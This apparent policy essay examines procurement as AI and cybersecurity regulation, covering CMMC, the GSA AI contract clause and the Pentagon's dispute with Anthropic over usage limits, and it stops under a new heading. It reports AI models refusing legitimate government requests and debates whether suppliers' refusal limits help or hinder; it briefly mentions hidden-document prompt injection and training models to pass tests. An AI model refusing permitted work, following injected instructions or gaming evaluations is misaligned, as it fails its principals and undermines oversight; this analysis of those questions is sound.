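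Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* explains that a company is liable for a false certification even if no breach follows. It also mentions a smaller settlement of $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation.

Suppose a company could save $200,000 by falsely reporting that it was secure. If it expected to pay $4.6 million when caught, lying would lose money on average once the chance of getting caught was above about 4%. With a penalty of $875,000, that threshold would be about 23%. The reward for whistleblowers raises the chance of getting caught, because the people who run a company's computers usually know which protections are missing.

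The law is much less useful against honest mistakes. A small firm may wrongly believe that it meets all 110 requirements because nobody there understands some of them. It probably owes nothing, because it has not lied, but its data are just as exposed as if it had. An outside assessor would have a fair chance of finding the problem. MORSE learned its real score from a consultant, and its legal trouble was much worse because it then left the old score in place.

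Ramish and Prince argue that the pause may increase the risk of False Claims Act cases. One reason is that companies must still affirm their compliance every year, but fewer will learn from an outsider's report that they are wrong.

### A signature from software makers

Besides CMMC, which concerns the computers that suppliers use, a separate federal requirement covered the software that the government buys. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to get into several federal agencies. In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which directed NIST to describe secure ways of developing software and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies require them.

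OMB chose self-attestation, and in September 2022 it told agencies to get signed statements from software makers confirming that they followed the practices. The standard form for these statements did not appear until March 2024. It required the signatory to confirm, for example, that developers worked in secure environments and that the company checked its products for vulnerabilities. A maker could instead submit an assessment by an accredited outside assessor, and one that couldn't confirm a practice could offer a plan to fix the gap.

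In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stricter system, in which makers would also send evidence and a federal cybersecurity agency would check it. President Trump cancelled this in June 2025. In January 2026 OMB also withdrew the 2022 instruction, saying it had put paperwork ahead of security. Each agency can now decide whether to ask for the form.

Defence contractors still have to meet the security standard, although they will face fewer outside checks. Software makers no longer face a common federal requirement to provide a statement, so a company that sells to ten agencies could in principle get ten different sets of questions.

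There was a good case for keeping some requirement on software. A software maker usually sells the same code to everyone, so safer development also protects hospitals and banks, whereas a contractor that secures its network for the Pentagon mostly protects the Pentagon's data. It is less clear whether the signed form made development safer, since agencies used it for less than two years and a company that already considered its practices adequate could sign without changing anything.

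### Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase

Private buyers have set security conditions too. Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme covers suppliers that handle personal data or Microsoft's confidential data. These suppliers must confirm every year that they meet Microsoft's data-protection requirements, and those doing riskier work also need an independent assessment or an accepted certificate. Enforcement is as routine as Kohl's charges for late shipping notices, because Microsoft's purchasing system checks a supplier's status before employees can give it new work.

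The requirements include a section for suppliers of AI systems. These suppliers must make someone responsible for the system, have a plan for handling AI incidents and carry out *red teaming*, which means deliberately attacking the system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft also uses ISO/IEC 42001 certification as evidence from AI suppliers.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organizations manage AI. An auditor checks whether an organization has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and corrects problems, but does not certify that any particular model is safe. Two companies could hold the same certificate and accept very different levels of risk, as long as each followed its own procedures.

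A supplier can show the same certificate to many customers, just as grocery manufacturers could use one barcode for every chain. But a buyer still has to test a model to learn how it behaves in the buyer's own business.

In April 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, tried to persuade its suppliers to give security more priority. Its chief information security officer, Patrick Opet, published an open letter aimed mainly at companies that provide software over the internet. He wrote that competition was leading them to put new features ahead of security, and that the bank had repeatedly had to cut off suppliers after hackers got into the suppliers' systems. One of his examples was an AI calendar tool that needs access to a company's email, so anyone who breaks into the tool may be able to read the email too.

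In his letter, Opet asked suppliers to make their products secure by default and to give customers continuous evidence that the protections work, because a yearly compliance check is not enough. The letter set no deadline or penalty. His criticism of yearly checks also applies to CMMC, whose certificates last three years.

Even a bank of this size may not have much power over its most important suppliers. Opet complained that many companies now have little choice but to rely on a few leading software providers. In Emerson's terms, the bank depends on these providers at least as much as they depend on it. A provider with thousands of large customers could treat the letter as mere advice, even though a small supplier would read it as a warning.

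### Lessons for buying AI

Schoemaker's paper, published in May 2024 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to apply this experience to AI. Schoemaker argued that the government could use its contracts to make AI suppliers manage risks, noting that NIST's cybersecurity framework had become a "de facto standard" worldwide, partly because companies that adopt a practice for federal work often extend it to their other customers.

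That argument is weaker for AI than the government's size as a buyer suggests. Schoemaker puts federal contracts at over $760 billion a year, but only $3.3 billion of that went to AI in 2022. For an AI company with mostly private customers, the government may account for only a small share of sales.

Schoemaker recommended sorting AI systems by risk and saving expensive audits for the most dangerous. The White House's 2024 guidance set the same minimum requirements for an AI-controlled sorting arm in a factory and the seeker that guides a missile. CMMC supports the recommendation but also shows its limits. The Defense Department sorted its suppliers by risk, but large contractors then pushed low-risk firms into the higher category. An AI rule would need a way to stop buyers from demanding the strictest level when others pay for compliance.

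The paper also called for mandatory training of the officials who write and manage contracts. Later figures support this recommendation. CMMC's managers wanted about 113,000 people, 70% of the relevant staff, to take an introductory online course within a year of the programme's start. By September 2025, seven months after the course opened, 267 had completed it. Officials who don't understand a requirement will struggle to choose the right level, and the highest may be the safest choice for them.

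The advice on outside auditors has held up less well. Schoemaker expected them to make up for the government's shortage of skilled staff, but the private sector was short of assessors too. AI auditing could face the same problem, since people who can evaluate advanced models are scarce and AI companies want to hire them. Schoemaker also wanted the government to make the final decision, whereas under CMMC an assessor paid by the contractor would have issued the Level 2 certificate.

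The last recommendation was to use contracts to make suppliers report AI incidents. Defence contracts already require companies to report certain cyberattacks, and the 2026 pause left that duty in place. A reporting duty requires little of a supplier until something goes wrong, so it avoids much of the trouble that CMMC had. But it may discourage suppliers from looking for incidents they would have to report.

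## The US government's contract clause for AI

In 2026, two years after Schoemaker's paper, the General Services Administration (GSA) wrote a standard clause that requires AI suppliers to manage some of the risks of their systems. GSA negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from, so an agency that wants a chatbot doesn't have to write its own terms. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on October 19. It lets agencies test AI systems and requires suppliers to tell them about weakened safeguards. The first draft, in March, would also have stopped suppliers from enforcing some of their own limits on what the AI would do.

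GSA also makes deals with *model developers*, companies that train the AI models others buy or build on. In October it got agencies a 40% discount on usage charges for Anthropic's Claude models, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The discount suggests that Anthropic values government customers, but without a minimum purchase, what it could lose by refusing GSA's terms depends on how much the agencies buy.

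### From White House policy to a contract clause

Under a July 2025 executive order, any large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that a federal agency buys must follow "unbiased AI principles". Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget apply these principles (M-26-04), require agencies to assess the impact of AI systems (M-25-21), and cover buying those systems (M-25-22).

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took its definition of American AI from M-25-22. It also required suppliers to provide the information agencies would need for their impact assessments. The law firm Bradley (2026) notes that M-25-22 directs all agencies to adopt similar requirements. In May the Department of Energy's *AL 2026-05* (2026) applied M-26-04 to the department's contracts, so a developer selling to several agencies may still face several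 sets of terms.

GSA released the March draft through a routine update of its schedule contracts, the standing agreements agencies order from, rather than through normal rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Companies had two weeks to comment. GSA then extended the deadline to April 3 and postponed adding the clause, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). In June, GSA published a second draft in the Federal Register.

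GSA issued the October text as a class deviation, an approved departure from its purchasing regulation. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, explains that contracting officers can use a deviation immediately and must use it from its effective date. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation, after another round of public comment.

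| | March draft | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AI that contractors supply, or use in doing the work | LLMs that process government data | LLMs that the government buys, but generally not contractors' internal tools |
| Firms below the prime contractor | Any firm that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
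| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" | "Unbiased AI principles" | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, without a cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

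### Oversight, reports and tests

An AI agent checking an invoice may search a database, select documents and pass part of the job to another model before it answers. The March draft required a summary of these steps, the reason for each choice of model, and links to the sources. The October requirement is looser. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the summary has to cover only steps that the system performs and records. A supplier whose system can't yet produce this summary can promise its best efforts and offer a temporary substitute.

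A system that keeps few records will have little to report. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An agency could learn from the summary that the agent had opened the wrong file, but might not learn why or whether the agent would do so again.

The March draft required suppliers to report a confirmed or suspected security incident to the contracting officer and the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, then send daily updates and keep the evidence for 90 days. It used the definition of an incident from federal information-security law, which would probably cover an agent that broke into another computer but not a model that gave a caseworker bad advice. The October clause requires contractors to report material violations of the clause itself within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*,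 an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Both the March and October versions require notice when a change to the AI materially weakens its guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The supplier must explain the change, its evaluation and any harm it found. It has seven days from when it identifies the problem. If a developer loosens a filter on June 1 and the contractor notices on July 1, the agency may not hear until July 8, after using the weaker system for more than five weeks. A contractor that never tests the model may never have anything to report. The rule would work better if the developer had to give notice before making the change.

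Agencies get more warning when a contractor replaces a model. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to let them use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. If another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor has five business days to forward that company's notice, and must make best efforts to provide the new model as soon as it is available. In Zava's example, Anthropic announced on September 30 that a Claude model would retire on November 30. A contractor that forwarded the notice on October 7 would leave an agency 54 days, enough for a 30-day test if the replacement was ready.

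The right to test is probably the most valuable of these terms for safety. The government can run its own automated tests on the system its staff use, so it doesn't have to rely on the supplier's signed statement or on an auditor the supplier pays. Under the March draft it could also keep the test questions secret, which would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass. But the clause doesn't oblige agencies to test, and those that do will need people who can write good tests. The Defense Department's trouble in training staff for its cybersecurity programme suggests that agencies may struggle to develop this expertise.

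An agency that dislikes the results can suspend the system, but its threat to do so is weak if thousands of its employees rely on the system and have no alternative. The March draft partly addressed this by requiring suppliers to let agencies export their data, including past conversations and uploaded documents, in open formats that another system could read. This makes leaving a supplier easier and the threat more believable.

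### The ban on refusals

The March draft included a rule that could have made AI less safe. Under this rule, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". The rule was part of a licence for the government to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved similar supplier limits on government use.

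The draft added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers set during training. This matters because training is only one of the ways developers restrict their models. They also run separate filters on inputs and outputs, and forbid certain uses in their terms of service. Suppose an agency asks a model for help with a kind of surveillance that is legal but that the developer prohibits. The contractor would have had to turn off any filter that blocked the request, but could probably have left the model unchanged if it was trained to refuse.

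One reasonable argument for such a rule is that agencies answer to Congress and the courts, while developers do not. Officials who study malicious software or investigate child abuse also need tools that won't stop halfway through legitimate work. But Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objects that the rule could override the safety and ethical guardrails that developers build in. Filters can also block requests made with an official's stolen password, or instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Agreed exceptions for particular kinds of work would have met the officials' needs with less risk.

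The rule also fitted badly with the rest of the draft. A contractor that turned off a filter to comply might have had to report within seven days that it had weakened the system's guardrails.

Large developers might have escaped the rule, because the March draft let both parties change the licence when an agency placed an order. The two sides could also have agreed to drop the seven-day notice, but not the government's right to test. A developer that the agency badly needed could therefore have kept its restrictions, while one that needed the agency's business more would have had to give them up.

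GSA seems to have retreated from the rule. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed a narrower licence in the June draft. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and Zava describe the October clause in some detail without mentioning a ban on refusals. This omission suggests but doesn't prove that GSA dropped the ban. The licence's exact wording still matters because the October clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service. If the licence no longer covers every lawful use, a developer's ban on some of those uses may not conflict with the clause.

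The March text would also have required suppliers to follow "eyes off" procedures, under which their staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. Suppliers could not have used the data to improve their models. These limits would have protected confidential information, but made it harder for developers to notice misuse of their models or learn from the models' mistakes. The October text lets firms that provide security, maintenance and similar services access the data, but only as far as the contract requires.

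### One contractor, one subcontractor and one developer

Suppose a prime contractor sells an agency a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. A subcontractor operates the chatbot, and a model developer supplies the model behind it.

| What the prime contractor does | March draft | October text |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the agency's questions to the developer's servers | It answers for both the subcontractor and the developer | It must pass the clause on to both, because both handle government data |
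| Downloads the developer's model and has the subcontractor run it | It still answers for both | It must pass the clause on to the subcontractor, but generally not to the developer, which never receives the data |
| Uses the developer's model only in its own office, to draft progress reports | It must disclose the AI and answer for the developer | The clause generally doesn't apply |

The March column follows from a broad definition of "service provider", which covered any firm that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed an AI system, whether or not it was a subcontractor. Jenner & Block noted in *AI for GSA Contractors* that the clause covered AI that contractors used to perform the work as well as AI they supplied. The June draft instead assigned duties to four roles. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM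 Contractors* that these duties could reach companies that had no part in the government's contract with the prime contractor.

In October GSA made the flow-down requirement depend mainly on whether a subcontractor handles government data. According to the Wiley alert, prime contractors must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data. Only firms that process, transmit or otherwise handle such data count as subcontractors.

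This limit is sensible for protecting data but poor for safety. A developer that publishes a faulty model for download has no obligations to the government under the clause, although it knows the model best, so the contractor has to find the faults itself. The exemption for internal use leaves another gap. If a consultant uses AI to write a dam safety assessment and gives the agency only the finished report, an error by the model could affect the agency's decision without the clause applying. A contracting officer can extend the clause to internal tools, but must first know of a reason to do so.

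The March draft had the opposite problem, because it made the contractor answer for a company it couldn't control. If the contractor spends $200,000 a year with a developer that has $20 billion in revenue, it provides 0.001% of that revenue. In Emerson's terms, the contractor depends on the developer far more than the developer depends on it. If the developer rejects the clause, the contractor must find another model, give up the government work or accept a risk it can't manage. Ward & Berry similarly said that prime contractors typically can't see or control how a developer trains its models.

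Under the October clause, the contractor must use best efforts in choosing and overseeing its subcontractors. To show compliance, it can provide copies of the terms it passed down, records of its checks and signed statements from the subcontractors. This is more realistic, but it brings back self-attestation, which worked badly for defence contractors' cybersecurity. For the largest developers, the government could avoid this problem by negotiating with them directly, as GSA did over the price of Claude.

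### What critics wanted and what they got

The summer consultation drew more than 75 comments. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. PSC said it would be unworkable to pass the clause's requirements down to developers of downloadable models, and BSA, which represents software companies, wanted GSA to remove the foreign-origin limits on open-source components.

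GSA met several of these demands. Nvidia had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", which is close to the rule GSA adopted. Contractors no longer have to pass the foreign-control requirements down for open-source components or for models whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. Models with only published weights don't get this exemption, so the rule doesn't follow Nvidia's principle in every case.

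Civil-liberties groups worried more about political control. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and two other groups named the "unbiased AI principles" as one of their main concerns. The March draft had required a neutral tool that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". A supplier that lost a contract for breaking the principles would also have had to pay for shutting the system down. The draft did not impose that liability for weakened guardrails.

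Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when GSA removed most of this language. She thought the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Suppliers must still provide documents about the principles on request, and the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supported testing for bias but didn't know what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought officials could still use the accuracy requirement to put political pressure on suppliers, though less easily than before.

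An agency could use its power to test and suspend AI systems against a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions, or against one whose account of history an official dislikes. The October clause increases the risk of political misuse by dropping the June draft's reference to unresolved performance problems. Publishing the tests and requiring a written reason for each suspension would make such misuse easier to spot, but developers could prepare for the published questions.

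Tillipman also influenced the rules on data. At a hearing in July, she suggested asking whether information is tied to the government's use of AI, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether many records together could reveal this even if no single record does. For example, a sudden increase in an agency's questions about one country could reveal an investigation. The October clause has a new definition that covers nearly the same points.

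Cost remains a concern for smaller suppliers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of government contractors, warned in April that unnecessary burdens could drive companies out of the market. The cost of audit records and testing tools would fall hardest on firms that sell little to the government, as with the Defense Department's outside assessments. If those firms left, GSA would have fewer suppliers and less power over the rest.

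### Use since October

Contracting officers must include the clause in new solicitations for the AI it covers. They can also add it to existing contracts, but Koses's memo requires "appropriate consideration", which generally means giving the contractor something in return. GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts on November 6. Bradley says companies have 60 days to decide whether to accept such a change, so if GSA kept to that date, some may have until early January 2027.

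It is too early to tell whether agencies will use their new powers. The most useful evidence will be how often they test the systems they buy, and whether they ever suspend one that their staff rely on.

Private companies can copy the clause's wording sooner. In November Zava advised them to ask for the same testing period before a supplier replaces a model, but warned them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A supplier that has built testing tools for the government can offer them to other customers at little extra cost, so even a small customer may get them by asking.

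## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

GSA's March draft would have stopped AI suppliers from refusing lawful government requests. The Defense Department was already demanding similar terms from its AI suppliers. When Anthropic refused to give up two of its limits, the department excluded the company from defence work and ordered other contractors to stop doing business with it.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

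US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without human involvement.

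In autumn 2025, during talks about a new use of Claude, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to drop all its limits. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy. In his AI strategy, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic agreed to remove most of its limits but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic was also concerned that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Better models could resolve that concern about reliability, but they would strengthen the objection to surveillance.

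Hegseth mainly objected to a supplier deciding what the military may do. He wanted "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should set the limits on military use.

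Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits, because it couldn't see the military's prompts or shut down a model after delivering it. It had to trust the department to keep to a signed statement, a reversal of the earlier cases, in which buyers often relied on one from the supplier.

### The ultimatum

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said many other vendors had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

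Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

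Walmart seems never to have dropped a supplier for refusing to use radio tags, but Hegseth carried out his threat within hours of the deadline. This meant losing a supplier he had praised, so he probably also had other suppliers in mind. A federal judge later concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

### Two designations and a wider ban

The supply-chain-risk label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic received two letters on March 4, each issued under a different law (the law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

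One law, known as Section 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. These systems include those used for intelligence, commanding troops or controlling weapons. The secretary must first find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones the department considered.

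The other law, Section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The department used it to exclude Claude from its information systems more generally. MeriTalk, a site covering government technology, says this label stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

Both designations concern products and services that the department buys, directly or through contractors. Hegseth's further order was not limited to those purchases. Suppose a hotel chain houses soldiers under a military contract and uses Claude to answer questions from tourists. Under the order, the chain would have had to stop using Claude, although the military neither bought nor used that service. A flow-down applies to subcontractors' work for the buyer, whereas this order also covered contractors' business with everyone else.

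This gave the department far more power over Anthropic than its own purchases did. Suppose a contractor earns $5 million a year in profit from defence work, and using Claude instead of the next best model is worth $200,000 a year to it. The contractor should drop Claude if it thinks keeping it carries more than a 4% chance of losing its defence contracts. If thousands of contractors reasoned this way, Anthropic could lose much more than the Pentagon ever paid it.

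The government's lawyers later conceded that no law authorized this order. Contractors still had reason to obey, because the department has broad freedom to choose its contractors and could quietly pass over any that disobeyed.

### What contractors did

Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. Several law firms suggested that their clients reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

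Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some of their members had used Claude to help build products for the government and had no clear guidance on whether they could still sell those products. The associations supported Anthropic, but the government did not dispute that contractors had begun to reconsider using Claude.

### Judge Lin's ruling

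On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the Section 3252 designation was unlawful and arbitrary, that Hegseth had no authority to impose the contractor ban, and that nine agencies had unlawfully ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products.

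Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor, rejecting its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and its claims against agencies that had not taken part or had taken only interim steps.

Lin reasoned that Section 3252 is about covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. The department's case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that it could not. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin replied that the department tests each version before using it and that many other technology suppliers could pose the same risk.

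Officials also weakened their own case. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "we are very close here".

The ruling did not oblige the department to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic challenged the Section 4713 designation separately in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 the court upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

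The appeals court majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude in its systems was a national security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

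On free speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. In the majority's view, weighing the risks was up to the president and the secretary.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. She evidently thought Anthropic did not meet that definition. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

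The two courts applied different laws and also viewed similar facts differently. Lin examined a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She saw no sign of malice, since the agency had been using the commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought a model that might refuse a military task could be a risk whatever its developer's motives. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's words point to different threats.

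### What remained in force

| Measure | What it restricts | Status after both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4713 designation | Use of Claude in the department's information systems, including by contractors | In force |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's sales for national security systems | Struck down by Lin |
| Trump's order to agencies | All federal use of Anthropic's technology | Blocked by Lin |
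| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military | Blocked by Lin |

After both rulings, contractors could use Claude for civilian customers but not on defence contracts. Civilian agencies could also buy it at the discount GSA negotiated in October.

Some contractors may stop using Claude altogether. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to do so, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company whose staff do both military and civilian work may find it easier to remove Claude than to prove that nobody uses it on a defence contract. The surviving designation could therefore have some of the same effect as the ban Lin blocked.

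On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

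### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department by 50% to 100%. It expected its total 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Its own agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times that, so most of the pressure came from the threat to its other business.

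The estimate was a forecast Anthropic made for a lawsuit, and Lin blocked most of the measures within a month. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions. In response, the government cited news reports from April and June that the company's revenue was growing, and noted that its valuation had risen.

Lin gave little weight to Anthropic's revenue growth after her March order, because it did not show what would have happened without the order. But the Section 4713 designation was still in force during those months, because the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend it in April. The reported growth therefore suggests that losing defence work alone did not cripple the company. It doesn't show that the designation was harmless, since Anthropic may have lost defence business and still grown.

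### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. Amodei told staff in a memo that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department was "safety theater". He runs a competing company, so his description of the contract is not neutral.

Hegseth's January strategy required the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. Developers that signed later presumably accepted it, though they may have added their own technical safeguards. Some of their employees thought the government had gone too far in punishing Anthropic. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

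### Can an armed force depend on a supplier's limits?

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander under missile attack may not have time to make that call.

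Both sides can accept a limit and still disagree about what it means. If software chooses targets and a soldier has five seconds to reject each one, the department might say that a human is in control, while the developer might call the weapon autonomous. There is also the question of who should settle such disputes, given that voters can replace a president but not the head of an AI company.

Anthropic's supporters can reply that the department was free to buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. This is a convincing argument against Trump's order and the contractor ban, because removing Claude from a housing agency's computers or a hotel chain's website does not make a military system more reliable.

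The department could switch to another developer, but that is a weaker argument against a rule about defence contracts, because contractors may still sell it products that contain Claude. Lin noted that ordinary rules already bar many subcontracts over $45,000 with companies the government has excluded. But those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include Claude. The department therefore had a reasonable case for restricting Claude in its contractors' military work. It could probably have done this through its contracts, without labelling Anthropic a potential saboteur.

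The freedom to buy elsewhere also depends on what other developers will sell. If every leading developer had kept the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them or build its own model. In Emerson's terms, suppliers can offset a buyer's power by joining together, but OpenAI reached its own deal with the department within hours.

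## Can buyers spread AI safety, or do they speed unsafe use?

The Pentagon used its contracts to loosen the limits on an AI model. Other public buyers hope to use contracts to make suppliers test their AI systems, explain how the systems work and report problems.

### The case for using contracts

A buyer can put a safety requirement into its next contract without waiting for a legislature to pass a law. It can also make the supplier impose the same requirement on subcontractors, and reward a supplier that spends more on safety than its competitors. Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, write that purchasing "may be one of the government's most effective AI regulatory tools". Doty works on AI for the city of San José, which leads one of the efforts they describe.

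*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) made an earlier case that buyers can spread AI safety, starting from a failure in Wisconsin. Courts there used COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, when they sentenced people. According to the paper, even after a defendant named Loomis challenged this in the state's supreme court, the courts could not work out how the software took gender into account. The state seems to have left that decision to the company that sold the software. The paper also cites a study that asked 42 agencies in 23 states about six such programs. Only one jurisdiction could supply the algorithm and details of how it was developed.

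Mulligan and Bamberger argued that buying this kind of software is a policy decision. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether it is worse to jail a harmless person or to release a dangerous one, and if the agency doesn't, the supplier will. They wanted agencies to make these choices the way they make regulations, with expert advice, public comment and written reasons. Their argument supports setting terms for suppliers, but it is also a reason not to leave those terms to a purchasing office that normally thinks about price and fair bidding.

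### What happened when US cities bought AI

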